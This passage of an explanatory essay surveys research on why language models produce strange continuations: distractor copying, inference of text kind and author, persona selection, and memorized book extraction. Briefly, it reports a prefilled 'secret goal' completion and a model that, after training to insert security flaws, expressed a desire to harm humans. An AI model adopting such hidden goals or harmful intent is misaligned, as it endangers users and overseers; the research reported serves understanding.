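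The tokens' probabilities typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and rose by a factor of 10 to 100. This matters less when the model is more certain of the right answer. For questions about capital cities, a distracting sentence raised the wrong answer it contained from an average rank of about 1,757 in the vocabulary to about 38, but the right answer still always ranked first. Its score was on average 7.69 higher than the distractor's, which corresponds to odds of roughly 2,200 to 1, down from 47,000 to 1 without the distracting sentence. At temperature 0, the model would have given the same answers. For questions about the inside color of fruit, the gap was only 0.97, or odds of less than 3 to 1, so a distraction could change many more answers.

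Meaning also plays a role. When placed before a question about Greece, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" had a stronger effect on "Africa" than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" had on "Asia". Repetition alone can't explain this, because each statement mentions its continent once.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. The researchers attached a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the switches to suppress the distraction while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, they needed to turn off 36 heads. The distracting answer then dropped back to an average rank of about 1,290, and the model did almost as well as before on other facts, arithmetic, spelling correction and translation.

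If researchers can turn off much of the copying and leave the right answers intact, then copying is one of several influences on the output. This counts against the claim that a language model only follows associations. The separation may be less clear than this suggests, because the heads differed by type of question, with between 30 and 110 heads per type. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, later identified a shared set of 2% to 4% of the heads in each of six models. Turning these off roughly halved the effect. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also examines whether each type of question has its own heads, and proposes a mixed account.

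In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were less affected by a false statement in the prompt but more affected by a random word. They compared seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the score of the wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word raised its own score by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. Relative to a token whose score stays the same, the false statement multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 16,000 in the smallest model and 10 in the largest, while the random word multiplied its own odds by about 2 and 7. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at copying and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned, but a random word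 contains no claim to filter out.

These are older base models. Liu and Chu tested 26 models, most of them newer, and measured both the probability of whole sentences and the accuracy of answers. Llama-3.1-8B became much less accurate when a false statement came before the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before the question of which country Tokyo is in. The base model's accuracy on such questions fell from 79.4% to 22.4%. After further training as an assistant, the model's accuracy fell less, from 79.2% to 55.3%.

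Liu and Chu also found that larger models were usually less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but slightly more likely to repeat a false one. That exception doesn't fit the results of Kukreja and colleagues, though they measured a single token and Liu and Chu measured a whole sentence. The prompt also raised the probability of *other* sentences on a similar topic more in larger models than in smaller ones. Liu and Chu take this to mean that small models depend more on the words themselves and large models more on topic and style. If so, the word-association view fits less well as models grow.

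### Priming without shared words

Associations between words also don't explain some effects of grammar. "The nurse sent the pilot a letter" and "A farmer sold the tourist a horse" have the same construction, but their nouns and verbs are all different and not closely related. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* found that models give a sentence a higher probability after one with a similar structure, and the effect held for a range of constructions. Jumelet and colleagues found that rare elements in the earlier sentence make the effect stronger, which a count of shared words would not predict either.

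In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) tested the influence of grammar with much longer prompts. They used minimal pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They placed up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences before each pair. They tested GPT-2 and five versions of OPT, a family of base models from Meta.

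| Text before the pair | Largest effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences that test the same rule | Up to 20 percentage points higher |
| Sentences that break the same rule | More than 70 points lower |
| Sentences that break other rules | Up to 20 points lower |
| Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia | Negligible |

The drop of more than 70 points occurred in the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, after more than 700 tokens of text. The model did far worse than chance because, after many sentences with a particular mistake, it usually gave a new sentence with the same mistake a higher probability than the correct version. Sinha and colleagues found that overlap in vocabulary or in the grammatical relations between words could not account for the results. The models must have learned something more abstract from the text, such as that its verbs do not agree with their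 subjects.

This need not trouble Marcus, because a system can be excellent at grammar and still not know that grape juice is safe to drink. But the results do rule out the narrow version of his view, in which only associations between words matter. A broader version could also include associations between grammatical patterns, topics and types of text, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the view that the model infers what kind of text it is continuing.

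### Whether people fail the same tests

Scott Alexander raised a different objection to the argument in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He summarized Marcus's reasoning as a claim that GPT-3 must lack the ability to model the world because it makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make. Alexander objected that people make such mistakes too. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that a five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that an adult has and uses the same processes, but less well.

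Alexander also cites the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told peasants in Uzbekistan that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what color the bears are there, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander concludes from cases like this that people have no separate faculty for modeling the world. He thinks the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds up more abstract ones, and that with enough capacity and practice some of these come to resemble logic. A larger language model might develop the same way. He is not sure of this and puts the odds close to 50-50.

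Luria's peasant is a poor parallel to GPT-3, because he refused to draw a conclusion from words alone and insisted on experience, whereas Marcus accuses GPT-3 of having only words. Alexander's brief mention of the Linda problem is more relevant. In that experiment, people read a description of a politically active woman named Linda, and many judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They make the error because they associate the description with feminism, yet nobody would say that they have no model of the world, so an error caused by association is compatible with understanding.

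In his reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objects that he never claimed to have proved anything. He writes that the failures of very large models are evidence that researchers should seriously consider other approaches. In a footnote, he dismisses the Luria example, arguing that it would matter only if AI aimed to copy people exactly, including their mistakes. He adds that nobody should get credit for building a machine that is as bad at arithmetic as people are.

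The footnote is right about what we should want from AI, but Alexander's point was that we can't infer from a mistake that a system has no model of the world. A better reply to Alexander is to distinguish evidence from proof, because an error can make understanding less likely without ruling it out. Marcus also acknowledges that some kinds of error may reveal whether a system works as people do. Comparing kinds of error would be more useful than comparing 73% with 63%, especially since Alexander tested only one child and does not report which questions she got wrong.

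Marcus's view is also hard to test, because he attributes the improvement in newer models to larger collections of word sequences rather than to understanding. He can therefore count failures as evidence against understanding without counting successes as evidence for it. He does say he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model that was just like GPT-3 but bigger, with "no extra bells and whistles", could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. But today's assistant models differ from GPT-3 in their training as well as their size, so even a model that passed would not settle the argument on his terms.

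## The view that the model infers what kind of text it is continuing

In 2020, critics of Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had not misunderstood the juice story. A base model has to continue a text without being told where it comes from, so every detail of a prompt is a clue to the kind of document it belongs to. A story that dwells on a careless mistake, a blocked nose and a drink of doubtful safety looks like a story in which the drink turns out to be dangerous. On this view, GPT-3's continuation was a sensible guess about the text, and the model could have produced it even if it had learned that grape juice is harmless.

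### Strange prompts and strange continuations

One blogger complained that Marcus and Davis described surreal situations and then penalized GPT-3 for continuing them in a surreal way. In one of their tests, a diner without a spoon tries to drink tomato soup with a pair of eyeglasses and then asks a neighbor to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis graded this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. The blogger replied that nobody tries to drink soup with eyeglasses either. The blogger also defended the continuation in which the drinker's brother looks on disapprovingly. Marcus and Davis had objected that the brother has no reason to be concerned, but the prompt could be an excerpt from a longer story that gives him one.

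In an online discussion of the magazine article, a commenter applied this argument to the grape juice. Someone who worries about a spoonful of grape juice presumably knows something that the reader doesn't, and GPT-3 had to infer what it was. The commenter added that GPT-3 gives the expected answer once the prompt makes clear that it is a logic test. Another commenter defended the continuation in which the lawyer wears a bathing suit to court, arguing that there would be no reason to mention the suit if he weren't going to wear it.

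Others in the discussion were not convinced, and one objected that the wording of a prompt wouldn't matter so much if GPT-3 really understood the world. But wording also affects what people say. A novelist who writes a story in which someone dies from a drink would still tell a thirsty friend that the same drink is fine.

### A speaker from Trenton and an award-winning story

Marcus had also given GPT-2 the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and counted the answer "Spanish" as a mistake, because most people who grow up in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. When Alexander repeated the prompt on a newer GPT-3 for *My Bet*, it also answered "Spanish", and went on to describe the speaker as a proud Latina who had worked in law enforcement. Alexander thinks "Spanish" is the better guess because Americans don't tell each other in English that they speak it fluently, so a person from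 Trenton who brags about a language probably means a different one. He then changed the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", and GPT-3 wrote "English".

The explanation also covers other cases. GPT-3 chose Greek for a speaker from Mykonos and German for one who grew up in Hamburg, and both languages are worth mentioning in an English text. Oddly, the Hamburg speaker added that she was not a native speaker. Alexander did not test the explanation by putting the Trenton prompt in German. If it is right, "English" should then become much more likely, because German readers would find that worth knowing.

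Alexander's rewording changes more than one thing, though. It asks for a first language instead of a fluent one, and it explicitly asks for the most likely answer. He also needed more than one attempt with another of Marcus's prompts, in which someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. GPT-3 put the keys in the speaker's purse. After a first rewording, it wrote that they were "gone" the next morning. Only a question-and-answer format produced the answer that they were still on the table. Rewording a prompt until the answer is right will often work. This shows that GPT-3 can give the right answer, but it is weak evidence about why it failed before.

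In *GPT-3*, a post about how prompts affect the quality of fiction, the blogger Arram Sabeti gave GPT-3 the title "They Come From The Earth" and the name of an invented author, and varied only the line above them. The first version described the text as an award-winning short story, and the second simply as a short story. In the third, the writer asked readers to "plz enjoy" the story, and the fourth gave its source as the website fanfiction.net. Sabeti published the first five stories GPT-3 wrote for each version.

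Sabeti reports that, as he had expected, the award-winning stories were the best and the fanfiction the worst. One award-winning story describes a crowd that gathers around a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one fanfiction story, children find something in the dirt and tell their parents, who call scientists right away. The fanfiction also contained more spelling mistakes. If "award winning" had only made related words more probable, we would expect the stories to mention prizes or juries, but none of the five does. GPT-3 seems to have responded to what the line implies about the writer. In 4 of 24 attempts, instead of a story, it produced something like a summary or a copyright notice, which could also follow such a line on a website.

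Sabeti ranked the stories by his own judgment, and he knew which prompt had produced each one. Some of the fanfiction is quite good, and five stories per prompt are too few to measure a difference in quality.

### A sum over kinds of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the idea into mathematical form. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability of models such as GPT-3 to pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. They assume that each document in the training corpus has a *latent concept*, a hidden property that shapes the whole document. For instance, a short biography on a wiki tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has learned to predict such documents will treat the concept of a new text as unknown and average over the possibilities:

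p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | prompt, *c*) × p(*c* | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts *c*. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, because concepts may vary continuously.) The first factor is the probability of the output if the text is of kind *c*. The second is the probability that the text is of kind *c*, given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(prompt | *c*) × p(*c*), so a kind of text gains weight if it is common and if it often contains passages like the prompt.

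The juice story shows how much this can matter. Suppose a story about someone pouring a drink can be a cautionary tale, an everyday anecdote or a puzzle. The numbers in the following table are invented. The third column gives the relative likelihood of the ominous details in each kind of text. They are 50 times as likely in a cautionary tale as in an anecdote.

| Kind of text | Probability before the details | Relative likelihood of the details | Probability after the details | Chance that the drinker dies |
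|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary tale | 0.02 | 50 | 0.435 | 0.5 |
| Everyday anecdote | 0.90 | 1 | 0.391 | 0.001 |
| Puzzle | 0.08 | 5 | 0.174 | 0.05 |

To get the fourth column, multiply the second by the third, which gives 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and divide each result by their total of 2.3. Without the ominous details, the chance of a death is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.015.

With them, it is

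0.435 × 0.5 + 0.391 × 0.001 + 0.174 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23.

The details raise the chance of a death from about 1.5% to about 23%, although the probabilities the model assigns within each kind of text have not changed. In an everyday anecdote, the drinker still has a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving.

A death with a probability of 23% can still appear at temperature 0, because the program picks the most probable token at each step, not the most probable outcome. Harmless endings can begin in many different ways, so the other 77% is split among many openings, while deaths may share a few standard phrases. Each new token is also evidence about the kind of text. If the words "You are now" are five times as likely in a cautionary tale as in the other two kinds of text, writing them raises the probability of a cautionary tale from 43% to 79%. The chance of a death then rises from 23% to 40%, even if it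 stays the same within each kind of text.

The example leaves out one important clue, the grape juice. People in cautionary tales usually swallow something more dangerous than that. If grape juice is ten times less likely in a cautionary tale than in the other two kinds of text, the chance of a death (before the words "You are now") falls from 23% to 5%. So a model that weighed all the clues well might have written that the drinker survives. A defender of GPT-3 could answer that a storyteller who mentions a teaspoon of grape juice must have a reason, which makes the story more suspicious. Both arguments are plausible, and the formula can't be used to choose between them.

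### The theorem and its limits

The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds for any corpus of documents with latent concepts, but a trained network may not follow it. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has learned the probabilities of the corpus exactly, and ask how it will handle a prompt unlike any document in the corpus, such as a list of unrelated people and their nationalities.

They assume that a hidden Markov model generates each document, moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token at each step. The concept determines how likely each move is. The prompt's concept must occur in the corpus and must allow every move between states. A separator, such as a line break, divides the examples and must not be much more typical of one concept than of another. Each example must begin roughly as a text in the corpus would continue after a separator.

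Under these assumptions, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that for every wrong concept *c*

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε(start) + ε(separator).

Here *k* is the number of tokens in an example, and KLⱼ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the predictions of the right concept and of *c* differ at the *j*-th token. The two terms on the right are the errors from joining unrelated examples. So each example has to provide more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins take away. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence for the same number of joins.

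Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a transformer with 4 layers answered correctly 60% of the time, and one with 16 layers 85%. A model trained on only one concept did not improve with more examples. A model trained on random documents without concepts did not learn from examples either, even though those documents contained every possible pair of neighboring tokens. The second result is hard to explain if only associations between neighboring tokens matter. The transformer also failed on prompts from five new concepts, so it could recognize kinds of text from its corpus but not work out unfamiliar ones.

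Reordering four examples changed the accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, much as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-3. A model can therefore be very sensitive to order even if its corpus has exactly the structure that the theory assumes.

The theorem is about long series of examples, whereas the juice prompt is a single short story. With so little evidence, several kinds of text remain possible, and the model has to average over them. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Position*. In the same setting that Xie and colleagues used, a model can match the corpus almost perfectly and still be unable to learn from examples, because prompts made of joined examples are so rare in the corpus that getting them wrong hardly affects the training loss. Networks may well handle unusual prompts sensibly, but good prediction of the corpus doesn't guarantee it.

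Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer trained on strings of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s. When given prompts that broke this order, it still balanced the two letters 43.7% of the time. Two other models that predicted normal strings equally well behaved very differently on the same prompts. This is a bigger problem for explaining responses to prompts like "Talk? Birds can" than to the juice story, which is fairly normal prose.

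### Authors and characters

Inferring the kind of text includes inferring who wrote it. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell describe GPT-3 as a "superposition of authors", meaning that its probabilities cover how anybody might continue the text, not how one particular person might. If a prompt says "Translate French to English" and then gives a French sentence, the most common failure is that the model writes a second French sentence, because the passage to translate could be longer than one sentence. They recommend prompts that fit the desired continuation and rule out the others.

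They compared several prompts for translating French into English, with these scores (higher is better):

| Prompt | Solved examples | Model with 6.7 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Names of the languages with colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Names of the languages with colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
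| Names of the languages with colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In the larger model, the format with colons did better without any examples than OpenAI's format did with ten. Adding one example made the results worse, and Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 had treated the example as part of a continuous story. They conclude that the model mainly uses examples to identify its task. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any of these prompts achieved. In the larger model, the prompt describing a masterful translator also did no better than the plain colons. These prompts probably helped because only an English sentence could come next, not because one of them described a skilled translator.

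*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models can infer the beliefs and goals of whoever produced a text, and that these inferences affect what the models write. In one example, two nearly identical prompts describe Pat watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is described as a physicist, text-davinci-002 writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Pat is described as never having seen the demonstration before, the model writes that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then correctly explains why this is wrong.

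A GPT-3 user produced a similar effect with a prompt that described a common-sense test taken by a friend and GPT-3. When asked which fruit they would use to prop a book open, the friend chose an apple because of its size and weight, and "GPT-3" chose a grape because it has a flat surface. The same model wrote both answers. The prompt included the statement that even the best AIs struggle with common sense, so a silly answer suited the character. But the model could simply have been imitating the silly answers "GPT-3" gave to earlier questions in the prompt.

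To see inside such a model, Andreas trained a small network on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. The training data consisted of 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about the authors. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations after the fifth token. When Andreas started the network with the average activations for the first type of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that author's beliefs. So the network had inferred the type of author, and this inference influenced its output.

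Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, although the network was not trained on star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Reviews suit this experiment because each has one author with one opinion. Most texts are more complicated, and Andreas acknowledges that models often lose track of the author. In one of his examples, text-davinci-002 wrote that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them when they were a child. No coherent author would write that, so inferring an author can't explain this output.

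The idea does help explain why the models tested by Sinha and colleagues came to prefer ungrammatical sentences after a long series of them. A writer who has made the same mistake 50 times will probably make it again, so a model that infers it is continuing that writer's text should assign the mistake a higher probability.

### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to imitate many characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. The paper appeared on a research blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and janus. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", janus describes the language model as a simulator and the characters in its texts as what it simulates.

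In their best example of framing, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips is a stock example in discussions of dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training would have encouraged this goal, so it would be a mistake to treat the continuation as a confession. As with the grape juice, the opening implies that something is wrong and the model supplies a conventional explanation. The example suggests that the mechanism behind the juice story still works in assistant models, at least if a user can write the first words of the response.

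Marks and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm humans. This did not happen when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but a programmer who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, and one who inserts them on request is probably not.

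Further evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who in 2025 identified a direction in the activations of several assistant models that separates the assistant from other characters. They found the same direction in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. What users write can have a similar effect, since emotional conversations could move a model some distance from its usual character.

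Even if an assistant model keeps what the base model learned about authors, it may use that information differently. *Represented but Misread* (2026) looked for information about authorship in base and further-trained models from six families. According to its subtitle, further training "changes how language models read out what they represent". Results on base models therefore may not apply directly to chatbots.

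### Beliefs inside the network

If a model infers what kind of text it is reading, its activations should contain something like the probabilities in the juice table. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities in small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, so they knew at every point what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state.

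One of their illustrations is a process that repeats a simple cycle: 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know the position in the cycle and gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. A first digit of 0 could be the fixed 0 or a random digit, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the observer should expect a 1 next with a probability of 2/3. If the next digit is another 0, the first one must have been random, and the following digit is certain to be 1. In general, the belief changes with each token *x* according to

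η′ = η T(*x*) / (η T(*x*) **1**),

where η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states. T(*x*) gives the probability of emitting *x* while moving from one state to another, and the denominator (in which **1** is a column of ones) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state is therefore three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the ideal beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear formula that converted the transformer's 64 activations into points in the triangle, and these points reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the center, so the formula could not have created it from arbitrary data. The formula also worked on the 80% of inputs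 that they had not used to fit it.

The transformers stored more information than they needed to predict the next token. In another process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token but to different predictions for later ones. The distances between beliefs in the network closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The same ability would help a model of ordinary text, because whether a story is a cautionary tale or an anecdote may not affect the next word but still determine how the story ends.

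Small transformers trained on strings of symbols differ greatly from GPT-3. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used more realistic data, written by a teacher model while a hidden process switched it between eight states. A student model learned from the text alone, and its activations contained a noisy version of the ideal beliefs. A control model that had seen the eight states, but had not learned how they follow one another, did almost as well, with a difference in R² of about 0.08. So most of the match came from recognizing the current state. Recognizing the state is enough for the juice story, where the model has to identify a cautionary tale but not predict when the text will stop being one.

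*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, on sequences from 40 artificial processes. The ideal beliefs were again present in its activations, but its predictions matched a simpler approximation of each process, so the model did not fully use the information it had. Evidence that a network represents the kind of text therefore does not yet show that the representation determines what it writes. Andreas's encyclopedia is stronger evidence for this because when he changed the activations, the output changed too.

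### Explaining any output after the fact

In the 2020 discussion, one reader replied that if a strange prompt excuses a strange continuation, defenders of GPT-3 can justify any output at all. This is a serious problem because, if the drinker had survived, the same critics could have called the prompt an everyday anecdote and invented different numbers for the formula to support that reading.

A later exchange shows how easily the view can be made to fit opposite results. Someone predicted that GPT-3 would ignore a rare but important clue in an otherwise ordinary text, and proposed testing this with a café review that praises the service and the lunch menu but mentions that the place is full of bees. Another participant gave such a review to text-davinci-002 and asked for more reviews. When the café had a neutral name, none of the three continuations mentioned bees, as predicted. Others argued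 that the first reviewer may have been joking or exaggerating, and that one odd sentence in a real review seldom affects the next review. GPT-4 later mentioned the bees in three of four reviews, and if the view fits this result as well as the earlier one, neither result is evidence for it.

Marks and colleagues run a similar risk. They discuss several outputs that no human character would plausibly produce, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or a response that first denies and then confirms that 3 + 5 = 8. They suggest that the model was trying to portray the assistant but lacked the ability to do it well, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write characters who get it wrong. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but if every humanlike output supports the theory and every other output is explained as a failure of ability, no output can count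 against it. They do say they are unsure how complete their account is.

The view can be tested if its supporters commit to predictions in advance. It has already failed on one: no kind of text gives "Promotion" as the color of a mango, so mentioning the word in the prompt shouldn't make it a more likely answer, but Niu and colleagues found that it did. The output must therefore depend on some copying of earlier words as well as on inference about the text.

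The theory also makes a stricter prediction about probabilities. Suppose a model has seen a series of coin flips and gives heads a probability of 70%. If it generates the next flip itself and then makes a new prediction, the new predictions must average 70% over many runs, because a flip the model made up carries no new information about the coin. Any system that follows Bayes' rule has this property, known as the martingale property, when the order of the data doesn't matter. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found violations of this property in language models, whose uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way that Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This rules out the exact version of the theory, but a model could still make rough guesses about the kind of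 text it is continuing. Supporters of a rough version should say how large the errors may be, because otherwise they could explain away any failed prediction.

Other predictions do not depend on exact probabilities. The framing should matter most when the kind of text is unclear. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the same assumptions as Xie and colleagues, defines a measure of how uncertain the task remains after a given prompt, and researchers could compare this uncertainty with the size of framing effects. They could also state the kind of text at the start of the juice story, for example by presenting it as an entry in a diary of uneventful days. The cold and the sniffing should then have much less influence on the ending. If they raised the chance of a death as much as before, the model would be responding to the details themselves and not to what they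 suggest about the text. (Experiments that add source labels during training approach the same question from the other side.)

The most direct test would be to sample several hundred continuations of the original prompt at a temperature above 0. Researchers could remove the sentences that reveal whether the drinker dies and ask readers to classify what is left. In the invented example, 96% of deaths occur in cautionary tales, so the deaths should come with other signs of that kind of text, such as the moral that GPT-3 added in 2020. If deaths were just as common in the continuations classified as everyday anecdotes as in those classified as cautionary tales, the view would be wrong about the juice story.

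## The view that the model reproduces stored text

Both explanations so far assume that GPT-3 composed the death in the juice story, but the model might have copied it instead. On this view, a prompt works like a lookup key, and the continuation is a stored passage or a splice of several. Writers make a similar claim in copyright lawsuits when they describe language models as giant copying machines, and technology companies reply that the models contain only statistical correlations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that both sides oversimplify.

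The lookup view has some strengths. During training, the loss falls whenever the model gives the actual next token a higher probability, whether it has learned a rule or stored the passage. Some text, such as a phone number, follows no rule, so a model can only predict it by storing it. Lookup would also explain why a small change in wording can have a large effect, because two prompts that differ by one word may match different stored passages. It would also explain why a continuation can fit the mood of a prompt but not its facts. For example, a prompt that mentions only juice could match a stored passage about a poisoned drink, and the continuation would then mention poison.

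The view can't explain everything a model writes, because the weights are far too small to hold the whole training corpus. It can apply only to the texts that models store particularly well.

### Which passages a model stores

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, proposed a testable definition of memorization. A string *s* is *extractable* with *k* tokens of context if the training corpus contains *s* immediately preceded by some *k*-token string *p*, and the model produces *s* when given *p* at temperature 0. For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the digits are extractable.

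Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters and learned from a public corpus called the Pile. They gave each model a passage from the Pile without its last 50 tokens (about 25 words) and checked whether it wrote exactly those tokens. Three things made this more likely:

- **Size.** A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages.
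- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus. The share rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

Larger models might simply be better at guessing, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

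These percentages are high because the sample was chosen to include many repeated passages. In a random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed only 7% of passages even after 950 tokens of context, and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

The effect of prompt length fits the lookup view, since a longer prompt matches fewer stored texts. A result from Carlini and colleagues on passages with 100 copies in the corpus also fits. 15.8% of the outputs matched the continuation they were looking for, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the corpus after the same prompt. In about half of that 32.6%, the model had reproduced a different text with the same opening.

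In one example, the prompt broke off in the middle of a saying by William James about how people receive new ideas. The largest model completed it correctly. A model with 2.7 billion parameters got the first half right, then wrote a different ending and credited the saying to George Bernard Shaw. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote a different saying and credited it to Thomas Paine. The Shaw version is partly stored and partly new, so a single continuation can involve both retrieval and generalization.

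### Whole books in open-weight models

The GPT-Neo models are small by current standards. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 newer or larger models with weights that anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used to train their models. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of 10 characters, and calculated the probability that each model would follow the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50.

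This test is demanding because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but the share varied widely between books. The table shows how much of two novels is in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability.

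| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
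| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*. At the other extreme, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from its six-token opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program compared several candidate continuations at each step and added chapter headings where the model tended to stop. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For this book and this model, describing the prompt as a lookup key is almost literally accurate.

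Repetition on the web probably explains part of the pattern. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that many websites quote. Longer prompts also helped. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of the book from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

They also checked their method for false positives by running the Llama models on books published in 2025, after the training data ended. In one of these novels, no passage other than the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability of even one in a quadrillion.

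### Books in commercial models

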